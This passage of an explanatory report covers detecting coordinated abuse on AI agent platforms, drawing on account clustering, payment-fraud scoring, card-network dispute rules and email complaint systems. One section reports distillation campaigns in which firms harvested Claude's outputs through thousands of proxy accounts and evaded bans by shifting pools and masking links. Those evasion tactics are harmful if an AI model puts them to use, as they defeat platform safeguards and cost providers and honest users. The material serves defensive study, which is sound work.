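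The last step is to score the cluster, because a legitimate business, such as a bakery with four branches, could produce the same graph. The score needs separate signs of trouble, such as complaints, disputed payments or earlier bans. If 1% of all accounts have such a sign, a group of four should have 0.04 of these accounts on average. Suppose somebody has disputed A's payment and a target has complained about B. The cluster then has two accounts with signs of trouble, 50 times the expected number. This ratio is rough because it is based on only two events, so it should only help decide which clusters a person reviews first. The reviewer can then also check C and D, even though nobody has complained about them.

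### Linking accounts by when they act

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. Facebook used the system to find groups of accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. The researchers reasoned that attackers have a limited number of machines and often work to a deadline, such as a promise to deliver a certain number of "likes" by Friday.

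SynchroTrap counted two actions as a match if they involved the same object, such as a page or an IP address, and happened within a set period, such as an hour. It measured the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of matches between them by the number of distinct actions they took altogether. For example, if one account likes ten pages, another likes eight, and six of the likes match, their similarity is 6 ÷ (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. The system dropped pairs below a threshold and grouped accounts by the remaining connections, as in the six-account example.

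In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged more than 99% of the accounts malicious. In the three uses where Facebook could compare SynchroTrap with other detectors, those detectors had missed between 76% and 98% of the accounts it found.

That precision is remarkable, but the researchers could not measure recall because nobody knew how many malicious accounts there were. Facebook also achieved some of that precision by discarding clusters below about 200 accounts, a rule that would have missed the furniture fraudster's 80 accounts. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts, depending on the use, were detected twice, in some cases because their controllers had passed Facebook's CAPTCHA or text-message challenge.

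The paper also proves an upper limit on the number of accounts that could attack one page without overlapping enough to raise an alert. For a week divided into one-hour periods, the formula gives a 50-digit number, which is too large to offer any protection. A more realistic limit is financial, because an attacker who spreads the work over more days or addresses earns less from it.

Synchronized activity is probably weaker evidence of a shared operator on an agent platform, where thousands of legitimate agents start work at nine o'clock because their owners chose the same setting. A platform could apply the same discount as before. Eighty agents that all call a popular email service at nine would then be very weak evidence, while 80 that call the same obscure web address would be strong evidence.

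### A newer method at a payment company

Liu's method, which a large payment platform now uses, first merges all accounts joined by hard links into single nodes, which reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million nodes. It then adds up the soft links between nodes. One algorithm turns each node into a point in a 128-dimensional space, so that nodes with similar connections lie close together, and another finds dense groups of points. Analysts review the groups, starting with the riskiest.

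Links lose weight as they age, falling by half in about 69 days, so an honest business that moves out of the fraudster's building doesn't stay linked to the fraudster for years.

Liu reports that the method caught about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as hard links alone. The gain came from groups that avoided sharing cards and phones but still shared devices or connections. Liu describes precision as high but gives no figure, so it's hard to judge how many honest customers the analysts had to review.

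*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested detectors on simulated payments, to which it added a fraud pattern that used several accounts. A detector without information about links between accounts caught 30 of the 39 such transactions in the test data, and a version with that information caught all 39. On the simulation's ordinary fraud, recall was slightly lower with the link information (88.4%) than without it (89.2%). Transactions from the same fraud ring could appear in both the training and test data, which made the test easier than detection on a real platform, where the detector would face rings it had never seen.

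### The campaigns to harvest Claude's answers

In the largest cases that AI companies have published, customers target the platform itself by collecting its model's answers to train a rival model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and companies do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and does not sell access to Claude in China.

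Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). The average was under 700 exchanges per account, which would not make a business customer stand out. The companies used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

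Anthropic had to establish that the accounts were connected and identify who ran them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, as if a program were spreading one workload among them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

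In September, Anthropic published figures for later campaigns, all from 2026:

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | not stated |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 during one ten-day operation |
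| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

A ban can cover thousands of accounts and still miss others run by the same operator. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against the whole operation, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require an identity check when an account shows signs of resale.

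All these figures are Anthropic's own, and they depend on which accounts it decided to link. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* describes an earlier letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and nearly 25,000 accounts to Alibaba. The September report gives more than five times as many exchanges, but its first pool of accounts is only a fifth as large. The two counts may cover different periods or use different criteria for including accounts, and outsiders can't reconcile them without the account records.

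Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, but its allegations have some outside support. The Hacker News reported that Google had disrupted similar attempts against its Gemini model, involving more than 100,000 prompts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the same kind of allegation against six companies. An earlier White House memo, quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

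### Where links mislead

A platform can correctly link accounts to one operator and still misjudge who is behind the requests, because the operator may be a proxy service that resells access to many customers. The service with 20,000 accounts mixed the harvesting with unrelated requests, and some of Alibaba's accounts also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also found that in ten days Moonshot had passed on almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. If one of those customers had asked for something harmful, a platform that judged by the account alone would have blamed the wrong party.

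Many of a reseller's customers have ordinary reasons for using it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that researchers and students turn to unofficial services because the official ones exclude their country or cost too much. A platform may still close the reseller's accounts for breaking its rules on resale, but it should not treat every customer as part of one fraud. It can't tell the customers apart unless the reseller labels each one.

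Residential proxies send traffic through home internet connections, so 80 accounts can appear to belong to 80 households. Blocking those IP addresses would also affect the households, which have done nothing wrong. Alibaba's first pool combined such proxies with disposable email addresses and virtual cards, whose numbers are easy to replace. Together, these removed several of the best links between the accounts.

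The job that the accounts are doing is harder to disguise. For example, Alibaba's system inserted the same fixed instruction into every request. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. They also recommend comparing activity across providers, because operators deliberately spread their activity to avoid detection at any single one. None of these signals is as strong as a shared bank account, since an eager new customer may also use the full allowance on the first day.

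Some accounts in a cluster belong to victims, because proxy services use stolen keys as well as accounts they have opened themselves. Facebook's staff found the same mixture when they reviewed accounts from app-installation campaigns that SynchroTrap had detected. Of these accounts, 29% were fake, and attackers had taken over another 64% through malware or by tricking the owners. Cao and colleagues therefore cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group, because a hijacked account might also contain its owner's legitimate activity. If a customer's keys were stolen, an agent platform should similarly help the customer replace them and keep the account open.

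Honest customers' accounts can also share nearly all of these links. A web-design agency might set up agents for 60 shops from one office, using one template and one company card. The shops' accounts would then have most of the links in the six-account example, including a hard one. If one shop turned out to be a front, closing the whole cluster would shut down 59 innocent businesses. The platform could keep a list of known agencies and ignore links that run through them, but that would give fraudsters a reason to pose as agencies. Liu warns of similar errors with families who share a phone, workplaces and internet cafés, and recommends human review and a way for customers to dispute the result.

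An operator who gives every account its own identity, device and connection may leave no links between them. Liu acknowledges that clustering cannot find such accounts. Keeping accounts separate costs money, which should deter someone who earns $2,000 from 40,000 texts, but a company training a rival model can afford it.

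## Lessons from payment fraud detection

If an operator keeps 80 accounts separate, the platform can't link them and has to judge each one by its own conduct. Card companies have done this for decades. They accept or refuse a payment almost instantly, usually without knowing what the buyer is buying, and may not learn for weeks whether they were right. They also deal with merchants who open accounts to cheat the public, the closest parallel in finance to customers who misuse agents.

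### The path of a card payment

Suppose somebody orders a $100 lamp from the honest furniture shop's website and pays with a stolen card number. The shop sends the request to its own bank, the acquirer, usually through a payment processor. The acquirer passes it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the real cardholder the card. The issuer then approves or declines the payment, a step called authorisation. If the issuer approves, the shop collects the money and ships the lamp.

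Only the shop knows that the order is for a lamp. It also has the delivery address and some details of the buyer's device. The acquirer can see the shop's sales, refunds and disputes, but not much about the cardholder. The issuer has years of records of the cardholder's purchases but knows little about the shop. The network sees activity for both the card and the shop across many banks, but mostly as amounts, times and codes.

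Three weeks later, the cardholder notices the payment and complains to the issuer. The issuer reports the fraud to the network and takes the money back from the shop through a chargeback. The shop can contest the chargeback, but in this example it has lost both the lamp and the payment.

### Turning clues into a score

This order looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't know about the lamp. A simple way to score it starts with the overall fraud rate and adjusts it for each clue. Suppose one payment in 500 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 499. The table gives invented figures for how much more common each clue is among fraudulent payments than among legitimate ones.

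| Clue | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Amount: twice the shop's average sale | 2 |
| Timing: 3 a.m. where the cardholder lives | 2 |
| Device: has tried six different cards today | 15 |
| Card history: no earlier furniture purchases | 1.5 |
| Merchant history: very few past disputes | 0.8 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 72, so the odds become 72 to 499, a probability of about 13%. Without the device clue, the probability would be under 1%. This method assumes the clues are independent, which they rarely are, so payment companies instead train models on past payments to learn how the clues combine.

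ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* describes the fraud detection system at Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses. The system uses hundreds of inputs, most of which are totals computed across all of Stripe's merchants. One input is the number of different cards used from an IP address. A single merchant could not calculate this, because a thief may try only one card there.

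### Where to set the threshold

A score becomes useful once the company decides how high it must be to refuse a payment. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss from letting a fraudulent payment through, and M the cost of refusing an honest one. Accepting the payment has an expected cost of p × L. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M, because refusal does damage only if the payment was honest. The company should therefore refuse when

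p × L > (1 − p) × M, which rearranges to p > M ÷ (L + M)

If L is $100 and M is $10, the threshold is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. The lamp order is above the threshold, so accepting it would cost more on average ($12.60) than refusing it ($8.74).

Of the payments refused at a score of exactly 9%, about ten in eleven are honest. The rule still refuses them because wrongly refusing a payment costs little. The rule also requires p to be a true probability, rather than a score that only ranks payments correctly, so about 13% of the payments scored at 13% must turn out to be fraudulent.

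A company can also ask the buyer for more proof, such as a code from the issuer's app. Suppose asking costs $1 in lost sales for each honest payment and stops 80% of fraud. With the same L and M, the cheapest policy is to accept payments with a fraud probability below about 1.2%, ask for proof between 1.2% and 31%, and refuse the rest. The company would now ask the lamp buyer for a code, and it would refuse far fewer honest customers.

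### Late and misleading answers

To train the model, the company needs to know which past payments were fraudulent. It learns this mainly from chargebacks, which arrive late. Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*, a guide for merchants, explains that card networks count a dispute when it opens, whatever its outcome, because resolving it could take months. Issuers also send early fraud warnings, which are reports of suspected fraud that may never become disputes.

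Chargebacks are also imperfect evidence. Some cardholders dispute a genuine purchase because they don't recognise it on the statement, a mistake the industry calls friendly fraud. Others never notice a small theft. A merchant can hide a problem by refunding angry buyers before they go to the bank.

When a company blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. If a model wrongly treats payments from one country as dangerous and blocks them all, the company will never collect the evidence needed to correct the model. The fraud rate among accepted payments may be low even while the company loses thousands of honest buyers.

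A payment company can estimate how many honest payments its fraud model blocks by accepting a small random sample of the payments it would have blocked. Suppose the model flags 10,000 payments and the company lets 100 of them through at random. If 30 prove fraudulent, the company can estimate that about 7,000 of the 10,000 were honest. At $100 each, the 30 frauds cost the company $3,000, which may be a fair price for that information. If an agent platform let suspected scams run for the same reason, it would be experimenting on the people the scams target.

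### Published results for card testing

Thieves often test stolen card numbers with small payments to see which still work before using or selling them. This practice, called card testing, leaves a clear pattern that a computer can detect by counting requests and declines, without knowing what is being bought. For example, Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) describes an attack as at least 100 requests in an hour on one range of card numbers, with half or more declined.

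In 2025 Stripe announced that its earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and that a new model had raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. According to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, the rate rose from 59% to 97%, which means the share of attacks Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%.

These figures come from Stripe itself. They don't include a false-alarm rate, so they measure recall but not precision. Stripe also had to create its own labels, because the card networks don't supply any for card testing, so an attack that Stripe failed to label would not count as a miss.

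Card testing is also unusually easy to spot because of its volume. In Stripe's *The 2025 state of AI and fraud report* (2025), a quarter of the testing attacks that Stripe blocked involved more than a million attempts against a single business. The furniture fraudster's 40,000 texts would be much harder to spot, especially spread over 80 accounts. But simple rate limits do help against high-volume attacks. Stripe capped the number of requests its systems accepted in a short period, and these caps alone blocked nearly 40 million card-testing payments in less than a year.

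### When the merchant is the fraudster

So far, the merchant has been the victim. Now suppose the owner of the sham furniture shop opens a merchant account to collect the "customs fees". The cardholders approve the payments themselves, so their cards, devices and locations all look normal. The acquirer has to detect that its own customer is dishonest, and agent platforms face the same problem.

An acquirer has a strong reason to try, because it must cover the chargebacks if a merchant spends the money and disappears. Acquirers therefore often hold back part of a risky merchant's sales as a reserve. If a merchant takes $50,000 a month and the acquirer holds 10% of it for six months, the reserve reaches $30,000. That is enough to repay buyers if 10% of the six months' sales were fraudulent, but not if all of them were.

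Mastercard requires acquirers to vet merchants before accepting them. Besides the identity checks that banks make on any customer, acquirers must confirm that the business is genuine and that its trading name doesn't belong to someone else. Since July 2026, they have also had to scan a new merchant's website for problems before processing begins, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, an industry blog post.

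After that, the acquirer compares each day's number and value of sales with the merchant's average over at least 90 days. A new merchant has no such history, so Mastercard recommends using the turnover forecast in the merchant's business plan. The acquirer can also compare the new merchant with others in the same line of business. An agent platform could ask a new customer how many messages it expects to send and compare actual use with that forecast, though a fraudster can forecast a large number to avoid detection.

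### Limits on disputes

The card networks also penalise merchants, or the acquirers behind them, for too many disputes. These are the main monthly limits now in force:

| Programme | Minimum number or value | Minimum rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, most regions | 1,500 disputes and fraud reports | 1.5% of payments |
| Visa, Central and Eastern Europe, Middle East and Africa | 150 disputes and fraud reports, worth $75,000 | 2.2% of payments |
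| Mastercard, excessive chargebacks | 100 chargebacks | 1.5% of the previous month's payments |
| Mastercard, high excessive chargebacks | 300 chargebacks | 3% of the previous month's payments |

The programme applies only after a merchant exceeds both limits in a row. Visa set its rate for most regions at 2.2%, then lowered it to 1.5% in April 2026 (Visa, 2025). The rate covers only payments made without the physical card, such as online orders. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* puts Visa's fee at $8 per dispute or fraud report. Mastercard's fines start at $1,000 in the second month and can eventually reach $200,000 a month.

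Visa also sets stricter limits for acquirers. It classes an acquirer as excessive at 0.7% of all the payments it handles, so the acquirer has a reason to remove bad merchants well before they reach 1.5%.

The choice of denominator for the dispute rate matters when a merchant is growing quickly. Suppose a merchant makes 10,000 sales in April and 40,000 in May, and 200 of April's buyers dispute their payments in May. Visa divides the disputes by May's sales and gets 0.5%, while Mastercard divides them by April's and gets 2%. A scam that grows fast enough can keep its Visa rate low for a while, because disputes over earlier sales are divided by a larger number of new sales.

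Small scams can escape both networks' monitoring. The customs-fee scam in the earlier example earned $2,000, which would be 100 payments of $20. If half the victims disputed their payments, the chargeback rate would be 50%, but 50 chargebacks are below either network's minimum. The minimums protect small shops from penalties over a few unhappy buyers, but they also leave small frauds to the acquirer's own monitoring.

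Mastercard responded to some of these weaknesses with new rules in July 2026. As Checkout.com's *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* explains, an acquirer must investigate within 72 hours if certain warning signs appear. For merchants with less than six months of history and more than 500 payments a month, one sign is that refunds and chargebacks together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days. Mastercard included refunds because scammers were using them to avoid chargebacks. Another sign is reports from two issuers that the merchant tricked a cardholder into paying. If the acquirer confirms a scam, it must stop the merchant's Mastercard payments immediately.

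Mastercard also sells issuers a warning score for merchants. Mastercard's article *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (Hyman, 2026) reports that, in a pilot with one issuer, the score detected about 80% of the merchants that the issuer had identified as risky, many of them up to 90 days before the issuer raised concerns. The article gives no false-alarm rate.

Visa has taken another approach in the Asia-Pacific region. Since October 2026, it has judged individual merchants on a combination of fraud, disputes and declined payments, without publishing the thresholds. This stops dishonest merchants from planning to stay just below the thresholds, but it also leaves honest merchants unable to tell how close they are to exceeding them.

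### Shared lists and disguised sales

When an acquirer closes a merchant's account for fraud, the merchant can apply to another acquirer. To prevent this, Mastercard runs a shared list of terminated merchants called MATCH. An acquirer that decides to end its relationship with a merchant for certain reasons, including excessive chargebacks, illegal sales and identity theft, must add the merchant to the list within five days. Acquirers must check the list before they sign a new merchant.

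MATCH compares names, addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers, websites and owners, and it also finds names that sound alike. If an acquirer looks up a merchant that isn't on the list and the merchant is added within the next year, the system can alert that acquirer. Agent platforms could use a similar system to recognise customers whom other platforms have banned.

A listing lasts five years, and a mistaken one can do serious harm. Mastercard lets acquirers accept listed merchants, but many may decline the risk. The list can also name an identity-theft victim who never opened the account, so Mastercard advises extra checks in such cases. It forbids acquirers to use the threat of a listing to collect debts from merchants. A merchant can ask the acquirer to remove its listing, but Mastercard's rules provide for removal only if the merchant has fixed a data-security failure or the acquirer reports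 that it listed the merchant in error.

A banned merchant may run its sales through somebody else's account, which is called transaction laundering. An illegal pharmacy, for example, could charge its buyers through a furniture shop's account, so their statements would show furniture. Mastercard recommends that acquirers in much of Europe look for buyers in countries the shop doesn't serve, products unrelated to its business, and customer-service contacts that nobody answers. Most of these checks require looking at the shop's website.

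Mastercard can charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that submits disguised sales, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer proves that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. It can waive the whole penalty if the acquirer takes part in a monitoring programme and stops the sales before Mastercard finds them. The waiver gives acquirers a reason to look for disguised sales. Without it, an acquirer that discovered them might prefer to keep quiet.

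Intermediaries can also hide bad merchants by accident. A payment company may process sales for hundreds of small shops under one merchant number, which makes one shop's disputes hard to see among the others' sales. Checkout.com's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026) reports that Mastercard will monitor the individual shops instead from April 2027. ChargebackHelp, which sells dispute-management services, points out in *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained* that this won't stop one merchant from spreading its sales over several numbers. That merchant resembles the fraudster with 80 accounts, and the acquirer would have to link the numbers to detect it.

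### The banks behind spam

Payment records can also reveal where an illegal trade is vulnerable. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied how spammers made money by advertising drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They collected three months of spam, followed its links, and identified the web hosts, domain registrars and sales organisations behind the sites. They then placed test orders to see which banks received the money. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 settled.

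Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Sellers could replace a blocked domain quickly and cheaply, but arranging a new merchant bank took more time and money. The study suggested that American card issuers could cut off most of the sellers' income, without filtering any email, by refusing certain kinds of payment to those banks.

The study measured how concentrated the trade was in 2010, not what would happen after issuers refused the payments. Sellers might have found other banks or disguised their sales. Even so, the study showed that investigators can achieve more by finding the service that offenders struggle to replace than by removing each message or website.

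In the customs-fee scam, that service might be the merchant account that collects the fees. If targets report the payment page, the agent platform can check whether other customers' agents send people to pages that use the same account. The platform usually couldn't identify the acquirer by itself, so it would need a payment company's help.

### What agent platforms can copy

The formula for refusing a payment works for any action a platform might take against an agent, provided the platform estimates the costs separately for each action. Suppose a scam would take $2,000 from its targets, and closing an honest customer's account would cost that customer $5,000 in lost business. The platform should close the account only if the probability of misuse is above 5,000 ÷ 7,000, or 71%. Pausing outgoing texts for an hour can be justified by much weaker evidence. If a pause would cost an honest customer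 only $50, it is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 50 ÷ 2,050, or about 2.4%.

A platform could also hold a reserve, such as a refundable $500 deposit from any new customer who wants to text strangers. The fraudster would then have to put up $40,000 for 80 accounts to run a scam that earns $2,000. The same deposit would be a burden for a small charity, so a platform might offer a low sending limit as an alternative. It would also need a fair procedure for deciding when to keep the money, because it can't rely on chargebacks for that.

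Staged limits should last long enough for complaints to arrive. If targets typically take three weeks to report a scam, a clean record after three days is weak evidence that a customer is legitimate. Mastercard's scam rules treat merchants as new for six months, which suggests that a cautious platform might keep its strictest limits for a similar period.

The labels are much harder to reproduce because there is no chargeback for a deceptive message. A person who pays a fake customs fee by card can dispute the payment, but the complaint goes to the card issuer and then to the fraudster's acquirer. Neither has reason to know that an agent sent the message, and the platform hosting the agent isn't told about the dispute. If the message only embarrasses the target or wastes their time, there is no payment to dispute.

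Platforms are merchants too, so they receive chargebacks on their own subscriptions. These can reveal that somebody opened an account with a stolen card, but a dishonest customer who pays with a valid card would leave no chargeback. Stripe sells merchants a model that predicts free-trial abuse, such as repeated sign-ups, and that it says is 90% accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common abuse is. If 5% of trials were abusive, a model that labeled every trial legitimate would be 95% accurate and detect no abuse.

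An acquirer may also have to repay a merchant's victims, whereas an agent platform rarely bears the losses its customers cause. Suppose a scam costs the target $100 and the platform $1, while wrongly stopping an honest customer's action costs the platform $10. If the platform counted only its own costs, it would act only when the probability of fraud was above 91% (10 ÷ 11). If it also counted the target's loss, it would act above about 9% (10 ÷ 111). More accurate estimates wouldn't close this gap, because even if the platform correctly estimated the probability at 50%, doing nothing would still be cheaper for it.

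Visa and Mastercard can narrow the equivalent gap among acquirers because they write the rules, collect fines and can exclude companies from their networks. No organisation has this power over agent platforms. Email providers faced a similar problem without a central authority and used recipients' complaints to decide whose messages to accept.

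## Lessons from email abuse desks

A company that wants to email 50,000 people usually pays an email service provider, such as Amazon SES or SendGrid, which sends mail for many businesses. The messages go to accounts at mailbox providers, such as Gmail and Yahoo. An email service provider is in much the same position as an agent platform, because it has far too much traffic to read and some of its customers are spammers. Its abuse desk, the team that handles reports of misuse, learns about many of these spammers from the people who received their mail.

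### From a complaint to a suspension

The simplest way to complain is to write to the provider. Crocker (1997), in *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions*, set out standard addresses for complaints. An internet company should accept them at "abuse@" followed by its main domain name, even if the customer responsible uses a machine with a longer name, so anyone can work out where to write. Crocker warned that standard addresses would also be easier for vandals to flood with junk.

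Most people who receive spam won't write to complain, so the email industry gives them a "report spam" button, as Falk (2011) describes in *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations*. Falk thinks an effective reporting system is unlikely without one. Abuse desks need a message's full header, the block of routing details that mail programs normally hide, and few people manage to include it when they forward a message.

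When somebody clicks the "report spam" button, the mailbox provider's software writes a report. *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) defines the standard format, which has three parts. The first is a short explanation for a person. The second is for a computer and must state the type of report (abuse, fraud, virus or other), the software that wrote it and the version of the format. It can also give the time the message arrived and the IP address of the server that sent it. The third part is the original message, or only its header if the mailbox provider wants to reveal less.

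The mailbox provider then sends the report to the email service provider through a feedback loop, an arrangement between the two companies for passing on complaints. Nobody reviews the report first. Falk defines spam as any message that the recipient chooses to complain about, and many people click the button just to leave a mailing list they forgot they joined. M3AAWG, an industry group against messaging abuse, keeps a list of these loops. One company, Validity, operates most of them, so a new email service provider doesn't have to make a separate arrangement with every mailbox provider.

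The abuse desk now has to find the customer. If the report includes the message's ID, the email service provider can look it up in its sending records. Gmail makes this harder because, for privacy reasons, it sends anonymous totals instead of individual complaints, according to SendGrid's *Google Feedback Loop (Spam Complaints)*. Google's *Feedback Loop* explains that the provider adds a line to each message's header with up to three labels of its choice, one of which can be a customer number. Gmail calculates the share of complaints for each label and reports the labels with unusually high shares, but only when a label appears in enough messages and enough different people have complained.

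How a provider handles complaints depends on its size. *ARF Is Now an IETF Standard* (Levine, 2010) describes a script that handles mailing-list complaints by removing the complainant from the list and passes all other complaints to Levine to decide. Larger providers also count the complaints against each customer. Amazon SES either places a customer's account "under review", which lets the customer keep sending while fixing the problem, or pauses its sending. It may pause an account without warning if the problem is severe, according to the *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*. Amazon also runs spam filters on outgoing mail, but a complaint count can trigger a review or a pause without anyone reading a message.

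Email service providers pass many complaints on to the customer so that honest customers can stop writing to people who don't want their mail. A spammer can use the same information to drop the people who complain and keep writing to everyone else, which lowers the complaint rate without reducing the spam much. When someone complains directly to Amazon, AWS withholds the complainant's address and the message from the customer.

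### Attaching a responsible domain

Complaints do little good if they reach the wrong company. The "From" line of an email is only text, and a spammer can type an honest furniture shop's address there. If mailbox providers trusted that line, the shop would get the complaints and the spammer would keep sending. Three standards deal with this problem.

With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them.

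With DKIM, the sending server digitally signs a message with a secret key. The domain's owner publishes the matching public key, which the receiving server uses to check that the domain signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since.

A spammer could still pass both checks by using their own domain while showing the shop's address to the reader. DMARC prevents this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets the shop tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail.

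None of this proves that a sender is honest, because a spammer can register a new domain and set up all three standards correctly. But complaints will then count against that domain. Mailbox providers also need to know who is responsible before they send a report, because spammers, Falk warns, may apply to receive complaints about other companies' mail so they can steal the addresses in them.

Since February 2024, Gmail has required all senders to use SPF or DKIM, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. Bulk senders, which send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. A company that reaches that number once remains a bulk sender permanently.

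### How many complaints are too many

The published limits are low:

| Measure | Recommended level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: messages reported as spam | below 0.1% | delivery gets worse, and more so from 0.3% |
| Amazon SES: complaints | below 0.1% | review at 0.1%, possible pause at 0.5% |
| Amazon SES: permanent delivery failures | below 2% | review at 5%, possible pause at 10% |

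A bulk sender with a spam rate above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that the sender can get this help again only after its spam rate stays below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

Suppose a customer of Amazon SES sends 50,000 messages in a day. Of these, 20,000 go to Gmail and 30,000 go to mailbox providers that return individual complaints. Sixty people in the second group complain. Amazon counts only mail to providers that report back, so the rate is

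60 ÷ 30,000 = 0.2%

This is enough for a review, but a pause would take 150 complaints. (Amazon actually calculates the rate over a typical volume of the customer's mail, which may be more or less than one day's.) If Amazon had divided by all 50,000 messages, the rate would have been only 0.12%, because the total would have included messages to Gmail users, whose complaints aren't counted.

Gmail calculates complaint rates itself, using only the messages it delivers to inboxes. Suppose a customer sends 20,000 messages to Gmail users, and Gmail delivers 15,000 to inboxes and the rest to spam folders. If 45 people report the message, the rate is 45 ÷ 15,000, or 0.3%. If the customer sends the same mailing the next day and Gmail puts all of it in spam folders, the rate falls to zero, although the customer hasn't improved. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* lists this as a possible cause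 of a sudden drop to zero. An abuse desk therefore needs to know how many people saw a message before it treats a low complaint rate as a good sign.

The limits are low partly because most unhappy people never complain. AWS estimates that each complaint may represent dozens of other recipients who disliked the message but didn't or couldn't report it.

Complaint rates are unreliable for small senders. If the furniture fraudster sent 40,000 emails from 80 accounts and 0.2% of recipients complained, each account would receive one complaint on average. An honest shop with 500 subscribers could easily get one complaint from somebody who forgot they had signed up. But 80 complaints about 80 accounts with near-identical instructions would be hard to explain innocently, so a platform should add up complaints across the accounts it has linked.

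### Warnings that need no complaint

A bounce is a message that the receiving server returns as undeliverable. If 3,000 of the 50,000 addresses in the example don't exist, the bounce rate is 6%, and Amazon reviews the account even if nobody complains. Honest senders get some bounces too, but many fewer than a customer who has bought an old list, because they remove dead addresses. Bounces also tend to arrive soon after sending, while complaints come only after somebody opens the message.

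Mailbox providers and anti-spam organisations run spam traps, which are email addresses used only to catch spammers. The operators never sign these addresses up for mail. Some are abandoned accounts, some use misspelled versions of popular domains, and others are posted on web pages where address-collecting software will find them. The operators tell Amazon when one of its customers writes to a trap, but keep the address secret. A hit is strong evidence of a bad mailing list, but it doesn't prove bad intent. A subscriber may have mistyped an address on an honest shop's form, or an enemy of the shop may have discovered a trap and entered it there.

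Mailbox providers also limit unfamiliar senders. Google advises senders to start with a small volume of mail to people who want it and to increase the volume slowly, because Gmail may slow or refuse messages if the volume suddenly doubles. Google doesn't publish a fixed schedule, and the safe pace depends partly on how recipients react. The gradual increase gives complaints time to arrive, as staged limits do for new agents.

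Agent platforms could use all three methods. A text-message service can report how many of an agent's texts failed, and a purchased list of 40,000 numbers would probably produce many failures. The platform could also obtain unused phone numbers and watch for agents that text them.

### Making the provider pay

Email service providers have a financial reason to act on these warnings. Anti-spam organisations publish blocklists of IP addresses that send spam, and receiving servers check incoming mail against them. Many customers usually share sending IP addresses, so one spammer can cause honest businesses' mail to go to spam folders. AWS tells customers that it may pause an account to protect the reputation of the shared addresses. Google holds email service providers responsible for their clients' sending and advises them to immediately remove any client who sends spam.

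Blocklisting can greatly change a platform's incentives. In the earlier example, a platform that counted only its own costs ($1 for a scam, $10 for wrongly stopping an honest action) had a threshold of 91%. If blocklisting added $90 in lost business to the cost of a scam, the threshold would fall to 10 ÷ (91 + 10), or about 10%, which is close to the threshold for a platform that counts the target's $100 loss.

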